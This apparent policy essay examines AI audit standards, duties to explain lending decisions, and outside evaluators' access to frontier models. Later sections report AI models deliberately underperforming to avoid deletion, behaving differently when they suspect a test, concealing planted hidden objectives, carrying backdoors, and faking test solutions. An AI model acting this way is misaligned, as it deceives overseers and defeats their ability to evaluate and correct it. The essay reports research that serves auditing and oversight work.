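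An auditor who checks a company against a European standard applies a rule set outside the company, but the company's own staff may have helped to write it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a Microsoft employee was the editor of both ISO/IEC 42001 and the corresponding European project.

### Expertise or capture?

The Commission defends the companies' role. Turning a legal requirement into a specification requires people who know how the systems work, and companies are the standards' main users. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, employees of AI providers would have to leave. Consensus also helps adoption, since companies are more likely to follow a standard that their engineers have already accepted as workable.

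Critics who allege capture say companies use this position to write standards that are easy to meet. Companies often arrive with an internal policy that can serve as a first draft, and the closer the final text stays to it, the less they have to change. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting, warned that a company could meet every requirement and its system could still cause harm. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and a co-author call for the Commission to take charge of politically contested standards by issuing its own "common specifications". The Commission had no plans to do so in February 2026, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

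The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 supports both sides. Large companies pushed for a text that suited them, and the Commission rejected it. But the flaw was in a definition, which a lawyer could check against the Act. Officials would find it much harder to spot a weak test of whether an explanation is faithful.

Corporate Europe Observatory also complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

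### Would a permanent board do better?

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that fixed standards for auditing AI are harmful as well as insufficient, partly because they age quickly. A standard written for ChatGPT at its release in 2022 would have been inadequate by the end of 2023, when the product had a new underlying model and could handle images.

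An outdated standard can make companies behave worse. Suppose a standard allows approval rates for two groups of applicants to differ by up to five percentage points. If narrowing the gap costs money, a bank has a reason to stop at 4.9. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, so that the model is tested on questions it was trained on. Developers who repeatedly test a model against a simple audit may even train it to deceive the auditor. As standards multiply, nobody has the authority to declare the old ones obsolete.

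Manheim and colleagues therefore propose a permanent board that would revise audit standards and advise auditors on new cases, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American accountants. Its standards would combine broad principles with minimum rules, and it would set up working groups for uses such as medicine. Auditors would examine the finished product and how the company trains its models and manages risk. They would report serious failures even if the company had since fixed them. A board like this could have dropped the two faulty SAEBench measures as soon as a researcher exposed their faults.

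The strongest objection is that companies could capture the board too, and Manheim and colleagues concede that the board would not solve this problem by itself. They want companies to take an active part, because the industry is more likely to accept standards it has helped develop. But if the board is always revising its standards, participants have to keep attending. Microsoft can afford that more easily than a charity can, and one expert from a non-profit on JTC 21 needed nine months just to get access to the documents. Constant revision would also give companies more chances to weaken a rule they disliked.

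The accounting board partly avoids this problem because its members work full time and must cut ties with their previous employers. An AI board could copy that rule, but it would then have to recruit people who understand the newest models and are willing to leave the companies that build them.

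## Do legal duties to explain produce accurate explanations?

A law can require a bank to give an applicant reasons for its decision, but the bank still writes those reasons. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that this makes such laws much less effective than they appear. If a bank expects applicants to use its explanations against it, it has little incentive to reveal how its system works.

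Researchers who study explanation methods usually assume a cooperative setting, in which everyone wants the most revealing explanation. Examples include an engineer looking for a fault in her own model and a company building a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. Bordt and colleagues call a refused loan an adversarial setting, because the applicant may want to show that the bank discriminated against her, while the bank wants a refusal that nobody can contest.

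### How can a bank mislead without lying?

The bank can choose among many defensible explanations, so it doesn't have to invent one. It picks the model, the explanation method and the method's settings. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on diabetes data. The models made the same prediction 94% of the time, but the explanations could differ even for a patient whose predictions matched.

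Counterfactuals leave the bank just as much choice. The researchers used a common type of black-box model and the records of German loan applicants, and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Each truthfully describes a change that would have altered the decision, and the bank can decide which to send.

The bank may also choose whom to compare an applicant with. Suppose a model unlawfully adds 10 points to every man's score, and half the applicants are men. A Shapley attribution will show that Alice lost 5 points because of her sex if the bank compares her with all applicants, but none if it compares her only with other women. In a similar demonstration with two invented groups, Bordt and colleagues moved almost all of the attribution from one factor to another just by changing the comparison group.

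Several experiments have shown that people can alter a model to give misleading explanations without changing its decisions, so a company willing to cheat could do this.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so an outsider cannot show that the bank picked the wrong one. An examiner who can run applications through the model could check whether an explanation is at least consistent with it. But they think she would do better to ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions for discrimination, as did the experiment with matched loan applications that revealed the effect of religion.

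Repeated contact can keep experts honest because people stop trusting those who are often wrong. Alice receives a single letter, so she can't build up a record of how often the bank is wrong. A regulator who reads thousands of the bank's letters is better placed to do so.

The argument is most convincing when an applicant suspects discrimination. In ordinary cases the bank's and the applicant's interests conflict less, because a bank that wants Alice as a customer next year has some reason to tell her how to qualify. Although there is no one correct explanation, a letter that blames a factor the model never used is false, and American law forbids it. A legal duty can therefore rule out some false explanations, but the bank still chooses among the rest.

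Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism does not apply to models people can read, although they knew of no research on such models in adversarial settings. Readable models still leave some of the choice, as the two-factor formula for income and savings showed, but anyone with the formula can see what the lender did.

### Do audits make companies build more explainable systems?

If a company cannot be trusted to explain itself, a regulator could audit its system and fine it for misconduct. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, use an economic model to work out how a company would respond. By explainability they mean how easily people can identify misconduct by an algorithm, such as discrimination that its owner did not intend. The model works as follows:

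1. The company chooses how explainable to make its system (x). Explainability costs engineering time and perhaps accuracy, but it makes misconduct cheaper for the company to find and fix.
2. The company decides how much to spend on compliance, which determines the probability that its system behaves lawfully (p).
3. At the same time, the regulator decides how often to audit (m). It wants to prevent harm but also to keep down the cost of auditing.
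4. If the system has misbehaved, an audit detects this with probability η(x), which may depend on how explainable the system is. The company then pays a fine (F).

The company wants to minimise the cost of explainability plus the cost of compliance plus the expected fine, which is

(1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

Suppose the regulator audits half of all companies and the fine is €10 million. The same spending on compliance leaves a company with a 20% chance of misconduct if its system is opaque and a 10% chance if it is explainable.

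| | Chance of misconduct | Chance that an audit detects it | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability doesn't help the auditor: opaque system | 20% | 60% | €600,000 |
| Explainability doesn't help the auditor: explainable system | 10% | 60% | €300,000 |
| Explainability helps the auditor: opaque system | 20% | 20% | €200,000 |
| Explainability helps the auditor: explainable system | 10% | 60% | €300,000 |

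In the first two rows, explainability reduces the company's expected fine by €300,000, so the company would pay up to that amount for it. In the last two, explainability increases the expected fine by €100,000 even though it halves the chance of misconduct. The company would keep its system opaque even if explainability were free, and if the system were already explainable, the company would pay up to €100,000 to make it harder to understand.

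The public would prefer the explainable system in both cases. When explainability helps the auditor, the chance that misconduct occurs and escapes detection is 18% with the opaque system (0.2 × 0.9) and 7% with the explainable one (0.1 × 0.7).

Lambin and Raizonville's general result follows the same logic. A company adds explainability until

cost of a little more explainability = saving on compliance − increase in the expected fine

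The increase in the fine is η′(x) × (1 − p) × m × F, where η′(x) is the amount by which a little more explainability improves the auditor's chance of detection. If η′(x) is zero, the fine does not increase and audits always encourage explainability. If η′(x) is large enough for the increase to outweigh the saving on compliance, the company makes its system more opaque than it would have been without audits. In the extreme case, when the regulator can detect nothing in an ordinary system, companies invest in neither explainability nor compliance, and the regulator does not audit.

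### Should companies have to disclose how explainable their systems are?

A regulator that knows how explainable each system is may reasonably assume that companies with explainable systems have less to hide, and audit them less often. If it audited them 30% of the time in the example above, while still auditing half of the opaque ones, the expected fine for an explainable system would fall from €300,000 to €180,000. That is below the €200,000 for an opaque system, so the company would choose to be explainable after all.

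But the regulator may also audit explainable systems more often because those audits are more likely to succeed, which Lambin and Raizonville call regulatory opportunism. At an audit rate of 80%, the expected fine for the explainable system would be €480,000. Companies that foresee this have even more reason to keep their systems opaque. The regulator would do better to promise not to target explainable systems, but companies have to believe the promise.

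Where audits encourage opacity, Lambin and Raizonville suggest considering either no regulation or a minimum standard of explainability. No regulation is hard to recommend on their own assumptions, because without audits the companies in their model expect no fine and spend nothing on compliance. A minimum standard avoids this problem but requires defining and measuring explainability, which they acknowledge is difficult. They also note that companies would have a much stronger incentive to be explainable if they had to prove their innocence.

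*From Black Box to Glass Box* (2025), the published version of the paper, keeps the main conclusion that audits may encourage companies to use black boxes. The result depends on how much explainability helps the auditor, which the model assumes rather than measures. The model also assumes that audits never find misconduct where there was none. If auditors often accused innocent companies of discrimination, an explainable system could help in their defence.

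Bordt and colleagues' argument suggests that the perverse incentive would be strongest for a bank with something to hide. An auditor learns little from an explanation the bank has picked for itself, so the bank risks little by providing one. But an auditor can check a scoring model that fits on an index card, the kind Cynthia Rudin recommends, as easily as the bank can, so such a bank has good reason to avoid using one.

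### Can full explanations harm customers?

An audit shows a regulator how a system works, while a refusal letter shows the applicant some of how it works. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) calls the first "audit transparency" and the second "operational transparency", and warns that calling both "transparency" hides how different they are. Lambin and Raizonville model transparency to regulators. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) examines transparency to customers and finds that requiring full explanations can leave both companies and customers worse off.

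In their model, two companies compete on price, quality and explanations. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). A lender whose model uses eight factors might explain two of them at a low level and six at a high level. Customers always prefer more explanation, but they also differ in which kind suits them. One may want to know what to change, while another wants to know how she compares with the average applicant. A customer's loss from an explanation that doesn't suit her is

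t × (1 − ξ) × distance

where t measures how much customers care about explanations, and distance measures how far the company's kind of explanation is from the one she needs.

Suppose t is €100, and a customer is at distance 0.2 from the first lender and 0.8 from the second. If neither explains anything, she loses €20 with the first and €80 with the second. The first lender can therefore charge her up to €60 more for a loan of the same quality before she switches. This difference falls to €30 if both lenders explain half and to zero if both explain everything, at which point explanations no longer give her a reason to prefer either lender.

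That makes the lenders compete harder on price, which can help her. But prices may fall so far that the lenders can't cover the cost of providing a good product. In the worst case, both leave the market and her right to a full explanation becomes useless.

The paper's title is more alarming than its results. Under a mandate, more explanation always increases total welfare (company profits plus the benefit to customers) as long as the kind of competition stays the same. A mandate does harm only when the required level of explanation pushes the market into a worse kind of competition or makes it collapse. Mohammadi and colleagues also find that a mandate set at the right level generally does at least as well as a rule that lets companies opt out, but they object to requiring full explanations everywhere.

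The 2025 version in *Marketing Science* changes the policymaker's goal from total welfare to consumer surplus, the benefit to customers alone, and also accounts for how accurate the AI is. In this version, flexible rules do better than either full transparency or no regulation, whereas the 2022 version found that an unregulated market could sometimes do as well as a regulated one.

The two economic models reach similar-sounding warnings from very different assumptions:

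| | Lambin and Raizonville | Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | One company and a regulator that audits it | Two competing companies, their customers and a policymaker |
| Why explanation matters | It helps people find misconduct | Customers value it |
| What it costs the company to explain | Money, and perhaps accuracy | Nothing |
| Whether the company has misconduct to hide | Possibly | No |
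| What causes the harm | Audits catch more misconduct in explainable systems | Rival products become too similar, and profits collapse |

Neither model accounts for whether an explanation is true. Mohammadi and colleagues treat an explanation as an amount of information, so a company can withhold some of it but cannot mislead. They also assume that every customer buys exactly one product. This is reasonable for studying competition, but it means that nobody in the model is refused a loan, even though loan refusals are the paper's main example. The result is therefore a weak argument against giving Alice her reasons, and is more relevant to a rule requiring every company to explain everything to all its customers.

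Lambin and Raizonville's warning is harder to dismiss, because it assumes only that a company wants to avoid being caught. But both papers show what could happen under certain conditions, not how often those conditions occur.

### How do you write a rule that someone can check?

A vague rule gives a company more room to choose a convenient explanation. In *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who understand policy and people who understand computing could write better rules together. For a ten-week summer project, they paired a sociology undergraduate who had taken courses on health policy with a computer science undergraduate. Each student had a doctoral student and a professor as advisers.

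After a week of background reading, the pair spent seven weeks drafting and testing rules. Each week the policy student wrote a rule for explaining AI systems, and the engineering student tried to comply with it using real models and public data. Her tasks included predicting heart disease, detecting breast cancer in ultrasound images and predicting loan defaults. She often looked for loopholes by designing an obviously bad model or explanation that still met the rule. The whole team then discussed what had gone wrong, and the policy student started the next draft.

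The early drafts were poor. One called for a plain-language statement of the "general functional nature" of a medical tool, and the engineering student did not know what to write beyond the model's name and the fact that the tool used AI. Another called for developers to state the tool's "confidence", which could have meant the model's confidence in its prediction, the reliability of the explanation or the model's overall accuracy. The policy student replaced it with a reference to industry best practice, but the engineers pointed out that no agreed practice existed, and he eventually dropped the idea.

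He also tried to prevent long, unreadable explanations by limiting them to three lines of 12-point type. This was the easiest rule for a regulator to enforce, but the engineering student couldn't fit enough useful information into the space, and the limit ruled out most charts. Without the limit, the explanations became longer and easier to understand.

The later drafts were better mainly because they said who an explanation was for and what that person should be able to do with it. The engineering student had assumed her readers were regulators and loan officers until the policy side asked what a refused customer would need. When she explained a heart disease prediction by the patient's age and sex, the team noticed that nobody can change these and preferred a chart that also included cholesterol, which a patient can do something about.

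The drafts also began to specify what counted as evidence. The seventh-week draft required a general account of how the tool makes decisions, written at the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old. It also required an explanation of each decision, and at least one concrete example of misuse and how the tool would warn the user. It covered people affected by a decision who never use the tool, such as Alice. A regulator could check whether a company had met each of these requirements.

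In week six the team realised that a developer might do all this and still leave users confused, so the evidence should include studies with people. A lender could show its letters to a group of applicants and ask what they would change before applying again. Doshi-Velez and Kim had recommended such tests to researchers in 2017, but the students saw that they could also serve as proof of compliance. The week-seven draft still did not require proof that explanations worked.

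Such a study shows whether people understand an explanation, but not whether it is true. The team relied partly on SHAP, a popular family of Shapley methods, to determine the model's actual reasons. Bordt and colleagues would object that the company can choose the version of SHAP and the comparison group. A regulator could make the rule stricter by fixing both in advance or requiring the company to disclose them.

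Some of the team's bad explanations were easy to spot. To test one draft, the engineering student deliberately built a biased model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She wrote that the model gave age heavy weight for patients over 50 and ignored it for everyone younger. The policy side noticed something was wrong, and their questions exposed the bias. Nahar and colleagues suggest that regulators may recognise bad explanations even if they cannot define a good one. This is encouraging, but a company trying to hide a bias would not write such a clumsy explanation, and the student who built this model was also there to answer questions.

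The experiment involved one pair of students, and no company's profits depended on the result. It did not produce a single rule that the team would recommend widely. But it suggests that spending two months repeatedly trying to comply with a draft, and to get around it, can expose faults that a legislator might otherwise discover only after the law has passed. The EU's public enquiries on draft standards collect comments, but commenting on a draft is much easier than trying to build something that complies with it.

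### Are the tools that lenders use good enough?

Even an honest lender can send an inaccurate letter if its explanation tool is bad. FinRegLab, an American non-profit that tests new financial technology, studied this problem with researchers at Stanford's business school. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) assess how well tools from seven technology companies and several open-source alternatives provide the information lenders need for three legal tasks: giving reasons for a refusal, checking for discrimination and managing the risk that a model is wrong.

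*Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, FinRegLab's summary of its findings, is cautiously positive overall. It says that the tools "hold promise" and that guidance from regulators could encourage more consistent and responsible use. The call for guidance fits the argument about incentives, because if lenders can choose among many tools and settings, some may not use a good tool even when one exists, or may use it poorly.

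In April 2026 FinRegLab followed this with *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting*, which it developed through discussions with banks. The banks belonged to a working group convened under a programme of their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. This arrangement has the same strengths and weaknesses as a standards committee.

Tests of explanation tools help show whether lenders give false reasons for refusing credit because they can't identify the real ones or because they don't want to disclose them. Stricter enforcement would achieve little if no tool could identify the factors behind a refusal, but if some tools can, a lender that sends false reasons has a much weaker excuse. These tests don't show how a lender uses a tool when an accurate answer would be embarrassing.

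### Do companies comply at all?

A New York City hiring law provides a useful comparison, although it requires bias audits rather than explanations. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish the results, and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for these documents as a job applicant would. They checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13, both under 5%. The true compliance rate is unknown because the law gives employers considerable discretion to decide whether their tool falls within its scope. An employer that published nothing may have been breaking the law, or may have concluded that the law did not apply. An outsider cannot tell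 which, and the researchers call this "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under a common rule of thumb, a difference looks suspicious when the ratio is below 0.8. Employers' tools may have been as fair as the audits suggest, but employers with worse results could also have decided that the law did not cover them, in which case the public would see mostly the good audits.

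Duties to explain can have the same weakness. A European company can argue that its staff were involved in a decision, and a South Korean one can argue that an explanation was not technically feasible. Such arguments are harder for American lenders to make because they must send every applicant they refuse either reasons or notice of the right to them. If Alice's bank refuses her and sends neither, she knows that it has broken the rule.

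She still does not know whether the reasons are accurate, and she could not find out by counting letters. Testing their accuracy would require a sample of refusal letters and the models behind them. Someone could improve the factors that each letter names, run the applications again and see how far the scores rise, then do the same with factors picked at random from the same files. If the random factors raised the scores just as much, the bank would have complied with the duty to send a letter without telling its applicants anything useful.

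## How much access does an outside examiner need?

To test refusal letters in this way, an examiner would need the letters and permission to run altered applications through the bank's model, but she would not need to look inside it. Finding out whether a language model behaves well only because it has recognised a test requires much more access, and the company usually decides how much to provide.

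| What the examiner gets | A question this can answer | Why less access is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Does the model treat two loan applicants differently when only their religion differs? | Without the outputs, she has only what the company publishes |
| Chain of thought | Did the model fail a chemistry test on purpose? | A deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake |
| Activations and weights | Did the model recognise a test without writing so? | The written reasoning may leave it out |
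| The ability to retrain or steer the model | Would the model behave worse if it did not recognise the test? | Activations may reveal the recognition, but not its effect on behaviour |
| Training data and company records | Did the company remove a problem, or only the signs of it? | The finished model does not show what the company saw and changed during training |

The chemistry question comes from a 2025 test in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, a set of chemistry questions with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy report from the think tank IAPS, the model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score. An examiner who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 was bad at chemistry.

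In practice, access does not always fit these levels. An examiner may get the activations from one part of a model but not the weights, or the company's records but no activations.

### Is it enough to see the outputs?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need more than black-box access. As far as the public knew at the time, companies gave them little more than that. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies and would benefit from deeper access, but readers can judge the argument without trusting them.

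How much access an examiner needs depends mainly on what testing can prove. A single harmful answer proves that a model can fail, but testing can't prove that it never will, because there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. A model may have a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as an odd phrase that sets off bad behaviour, and an examiner who never types the phrase will not find it. A company that knows the tests in advance can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

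An examiner with the model's weights can search for failures more efficiently. She can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use them to look for an input that makes the model fail. She can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples to see whether its safety training removed a dangerous ability or just suppressed it.

Access to a model's internals may also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can only look for pandering in many test conversations. With access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, she can train a classifier to tell whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, Casper and colleagues consider this stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers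 to the user's politics. I would be cautious, because the classifier may just be poor, like the ten simple detectors that Donnelly and colleagues tried.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box auditing works on any kind of model and produces concrete evidence about the particular system being examined. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice.

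That is about right for the scoring model at Alice's bank, since a formula gives the same score whether or not someone is testing it, but it is wrong for a language model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Such behaviour has strengthened the case for deeper access more than anything else since 2024. Reading a model's written reasoning helps less than it used to, because newer models often recognise a test without mentioning it.

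### Would o3 have behaved worse if it had not suspected a test?

Apollo Research and OpenAI measured the effect of such suspicions on o3. They gave the model tests in which it could take covert actions, which are roughly acts of misbehaviour that it hides, and edited its chain of thought:

1. Where o3 had written that it might be in a test, the researchers removed that reasoning. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.
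2. They also did the reverse, and inserted reasoning about being tested. The rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

These figures come from Apollo Research's policy paper of May 2026. The starting rates differ, probably because the researchers could remove such reasoning only where o3 had written it, and could usefully insert it only where o3 had not. The two edits moved the rate in opposite directions, which is hard to explain as the model merely reacting to edited reasoning that looks odd.

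An examiner limited to outputs could not have run this experiment. She would not see the reasoning, so she could not find the sentences to remove, and she could not make the model continue from an edited version. She could say in her prompt that this was not a test, but the model might still respond as if it were one, and the extra sentence would change the task.

The experiment also works only if the model writes down its suspicions. If it doesn't, the examiner has nothing to delete and must instead steer the model by changing its activations while it runs. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and found that the model helped more with misuse but that its deception changed little. The effect of test awareness evidently varies between models and kinds of behaviour, so one experiment on o3 is not enough to determine how far to trust tests of its successors.

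### Who won Anthropic's auditing game?

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model and asked four teams of researchers to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited a model with the same objective, report that the training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. These preferences ranged from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.

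*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. According to *When AI Snitches*, a blog post about the game by the software company Maxim AI, those three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send inputs and read outputs.

The result seems to strongly favor deeper access, but we can't tell from the game which part of the access mattered. All but one of the teams had both the weights and the training data, and that one had neither. However, according to the blog post, all three winners found the planted documents in the training data.

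Later work suggests that success depended mostly on the training data. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, repeated the game with AI agents in place of people and found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that one of the interpretability tools, a sparse autoencoder, helped only when its own training data included the planted documents. The agents failed when those documents were left out. The autoencoder may therefore have been largely a complicated way to search for the documents.

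The best evidence that a model's internals alone can reveal a hidden objective comes from the tool that turns activations into text. It sometimes found the audited model's hidden objective without the training data, although most attempts failed. The researchers built the tool from a copy of that model, so an outside examiner would need the weights to do the same.

Extra data did not always help, either. Agents that could search all of the training data did worse than agents that could search only the data from the first stage. Those with full access seemed to assume the fault came from the later stages and mostly looked there.

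Anthropic has since planted the same kind of objective in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and released it with the training data. Outsiders can now repeat the game, giving some teams the weights and others the data.

### Can better questions make up for less access?

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on a much larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, across 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

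| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Choose the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Steer the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second AI model to write many varied inputs. One model, for example, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this, and no white-box tool helped. But when the investigator had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in at least 14 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

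White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the investigator slightly worse on models with stronger training against confession. Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence but failed to use it. For example, when auditing a model that faked its solutions to programming tests, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of those tests, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

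This is good evidence that more access does not always produce a better audit. But an ordinary chat window offers none of the three best tools, so a company would still have to give examiners more access than its customers get. *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), which Sheshadri and colleagues cite, also reports another experiment in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

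The ranking may also depend on how researchers made the test models. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined two other collections of models with planted behaviours and found that the training had damaged many of them. In one collection, models trained to answer only yes or no about whether to buy a car gave no reasons when asked to explain themselves. Across 19 models in the other, a tool that reads activations as words worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). White-box tools may therefore look weak partly because the test models are damaged. But narrow training can also leave traces in the activations that make a planted behaviour unrealistically easy to find.

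The access an examiner needs therefore depends on what she is trying to establish. To test for discrimination in lending, she may need only the model's outputs. To check a claim that a model's awareness of being tested does not affect its behaviour, she needs to be able to edit or steer the model. Casper and colleagues want audit reports to state both the access and the methods, which seems right, since readers can't learn much from one without the other.

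### What does the EU's Code of Practice promise?

The EU has written down what access evaluators should get. The safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission appointed independent experts as chairs to lead the drafting, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions dedicated workshops for AI companies.

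Appendix 3.4 covers every team that tests a model, including the company's own. Appendix 3.5 adds rules for outsiders.

| | In-house evaluators | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| When the company needs them | For each full risk assessment | The same, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, or the company searched and found nobody qualified |
| Access to the model | "Adequate", including activations, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate | The same, subject to background checks |
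| Information | Training data, system prompt and earlier test results, as appropriate | The same |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most tests | The same |
| Secrecy | No special rule | Evaluators must protect company secrets, and the company may not store or analyse their tests without permission |

On paper, outside examiners get almost as much access as insiders. They must also be independent, which the Code defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company.

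The phrase "as appropriate" is the weak point, because the company is the first to judge what is appropriate. The list of access types does not mention steering. A company may also go without outside evaluators if it searches and finds none, and the Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company then only has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

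Practice has been less generous than the text. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. They propose three levels to make the Code's wording more precise:

- Black-box access with minimal information would count as "best practice", and might suit a minor update.
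- Limited access to internals with substantial information would count as "the state of the art", and might suit a large jump in ability.
- White-box access with comprehensive information would count as "more innovative". It might suit cases where the decision to release a model depends on the outside test.

These labels matter because the Code requires at least state-of-the-art methods for reducing the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues interpreted white-box access as going beyond that standard. By May, Apollo Research was arguing that evaluators could not meet the standard without white-box access, at least when testing whether humans might lose control of a model.

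### Should outsiders get the same access as insiders?

Apollo Research made that argument jointly with AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies. They make three proposals:

1. Every outside evaluator should get at least the raw chain of thought, the activations, the relevant tools, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune it, meaning to train it further.
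2. If a company steers its model to reduce test awareness during safety tests, outside evaluators should be able to do so as well.
3. More generally, if the company's own tests relied on some form of access, outsiders should get an equivalent. The company can refuse only if it shows that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well.

The third proposal puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows whether a form of access was useful because its staff used it. If Anthropic needed the model's activations to learn how often it recognised that it was being tested, the company would struggle to argue that an outside evaluator can answer the same question without them.

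If the third proposal's equal-access rule stood alone, though, a company that never examined its model's activations would not have to let outsiders examine them. It might therefore prefer to stay ignorant, much as companies in Lambin and Raizonville's model prefer opaque systems. The minimum in the first proposal mostly solves this. Apollo Research would also gain business from the change, but other evaluators could use the rule too, so that is no reason to reject it.

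The three proposals mainly concern the finished model. In July, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) also called for access to the training process. Suppose a company notices alarming reasoning halfway through training, then trains the model on examples of nicer reasoning. If it does this often enough, the final model may write nothing alarming even though the underlying tendency remains. An examiner could discover this by testing earlier versions, inspecting the training data, or reading a record of what the company saw and how it responded.

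Apollo Research concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this correction is too much. It also says that companies have little reason to open their training runs to outsiders who lack expertise, but outsiders cannot gain that expertise without access. It suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data used between two versions of a model that behave very differently.

### Trade secrets, stolen weights and staff time

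Companies have three main objections to deeper access, and they call for different answers.

The most serious risk of giving outside examiners full access is that someone could steal the weights. A thief could use the model without paying for its training and could remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest letting examiners run their analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. This gives examiners most of the benefits of white-box access, but the interface needs careful design because some internal data would let an examiner reconstruct parts of the model. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design.

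Another option is for examiners to work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) considered on-site work the best arrangement but unfeasible at the time. Some companies have since brought evaluators inside, so that judgement about feasibility now looks too pessimistic.

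Confidential computing could reduce the need for travel. It uses special hardware that keeps the model and the examiner's tests encrypted while they are in use, and lets each side verify which software is running. The examiner would receive only the results that both sides had agreed to release. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the hardware as ready, but researchers still have to build and test the software that would let examiners study a model this way. The Code already calls for companies to use confidential computing, as appropriate, to protect unreleased weights, so some of that investment could also support outside examinations.

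Such a system could also protect the examiner. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI*, point out that a company that sees the test questions could train its model on them. A company could also submit one version of a model for testing and sell another. They suggest giving each version an identification number that reveals nothing about its design, so that examiners and customers can check that they have the same version.

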